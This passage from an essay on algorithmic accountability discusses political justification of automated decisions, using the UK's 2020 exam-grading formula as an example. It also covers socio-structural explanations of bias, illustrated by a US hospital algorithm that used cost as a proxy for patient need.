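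The standards for judging the answers would come from politics as well as existing law. Pamuk argues that new systems create winners and losers much as a new budget does, so being legal does not make them fair. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the UK government used a formula (not a machine-learned one) to assign grades for canceled school-leaving exams, based on each school's past results and rankings of its students. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. In Pamuk's view the formula broke no law, but protests followed and two senior officials resigned.

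Pamuk argues that the government's justification made this possible. Officials had explained that they wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the results close to those of earlier years, so the public could connect the unfair pattern to a deliberate choice. The case is weaker evidence than it seems, because even without a justification, students could see that their grades were lower than expected. The explanation may have helped them decide whom to blame more than it helped them discover the problem.

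Pamuk is less troubled by self-serving reasons than a court would be. Officials may appeal to their own party's values, and opponents, journalists and voters can reject what they say. For this to work, the public needs facts that officials did not select, such as the grades for each type of school. Pamuk concedes that success also depends on an engaged audience and effective ways to sanction officials.

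The approach is harder to apply to a feed run by a private company. Users can complain or leave, but they cannot vote out the company's managers. A legislature could require the company to defend its choice of weights at a public hearing, but that would be a new legal duty, and the company might have good commercial reasons for its choice that it would rather not disclose.

### Explanations from social structure

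Some outcomes have causes beyond the model and its developers' intentions. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, call an account of such causes a *socio-structural explanation*. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance to give only one A, and Mary gets it. Mary's exam was original and thoughtful, but that does not fully explain her A, since several students may have written exams like that. She got the A because her exam was the best and the grading rule allowed only one.

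Their main case is an algorithm that US hospitals used to decide which patients should receive extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues had found that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The algorithm used predicted cost of care as a measure of need, but care for Black patients cost an average of $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients therefore had to be much sicker than white patients to qualify for the extra care.

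A conventional explanation of the model would probably identify past costs as the most important input. That would be accurate and might even seem reassuring, since sicker people usually cost more to treat. Smart and Kasirzadeh add that Black patients had lower costs because of unequal access to care and a history of exclusion and underinvestment. This explains why a seemingly sensible input produced a biased result.

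Such explanations can also be self-serving. A developer could blame society for the bias and say little about its own decision to predict costs. Smart and Kasirzadeh avoid this by including that decision in their explanation.

Checking these explanations takes more than one kind of evidence. Health records can establish that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and the algorithm's design shows that it predicted costs, but neither establishes why less money went to Black patients' care. The pay gap between women and men, which Smart and Kasirzadeh discuss, is an example of a disparity with competing explanations. People have attributed it to biology, individual choices and social structure. Someone who offers a structural explanation needs evidence that favors it over its rivals, and Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that many machine-learning practitioners lack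 the training or time to analyze social structures.

But the hospitals could act without settling every historical question. Once they know that costs understate how sick Black patients are, they can ask for a model that predicts a more direct measure of health.
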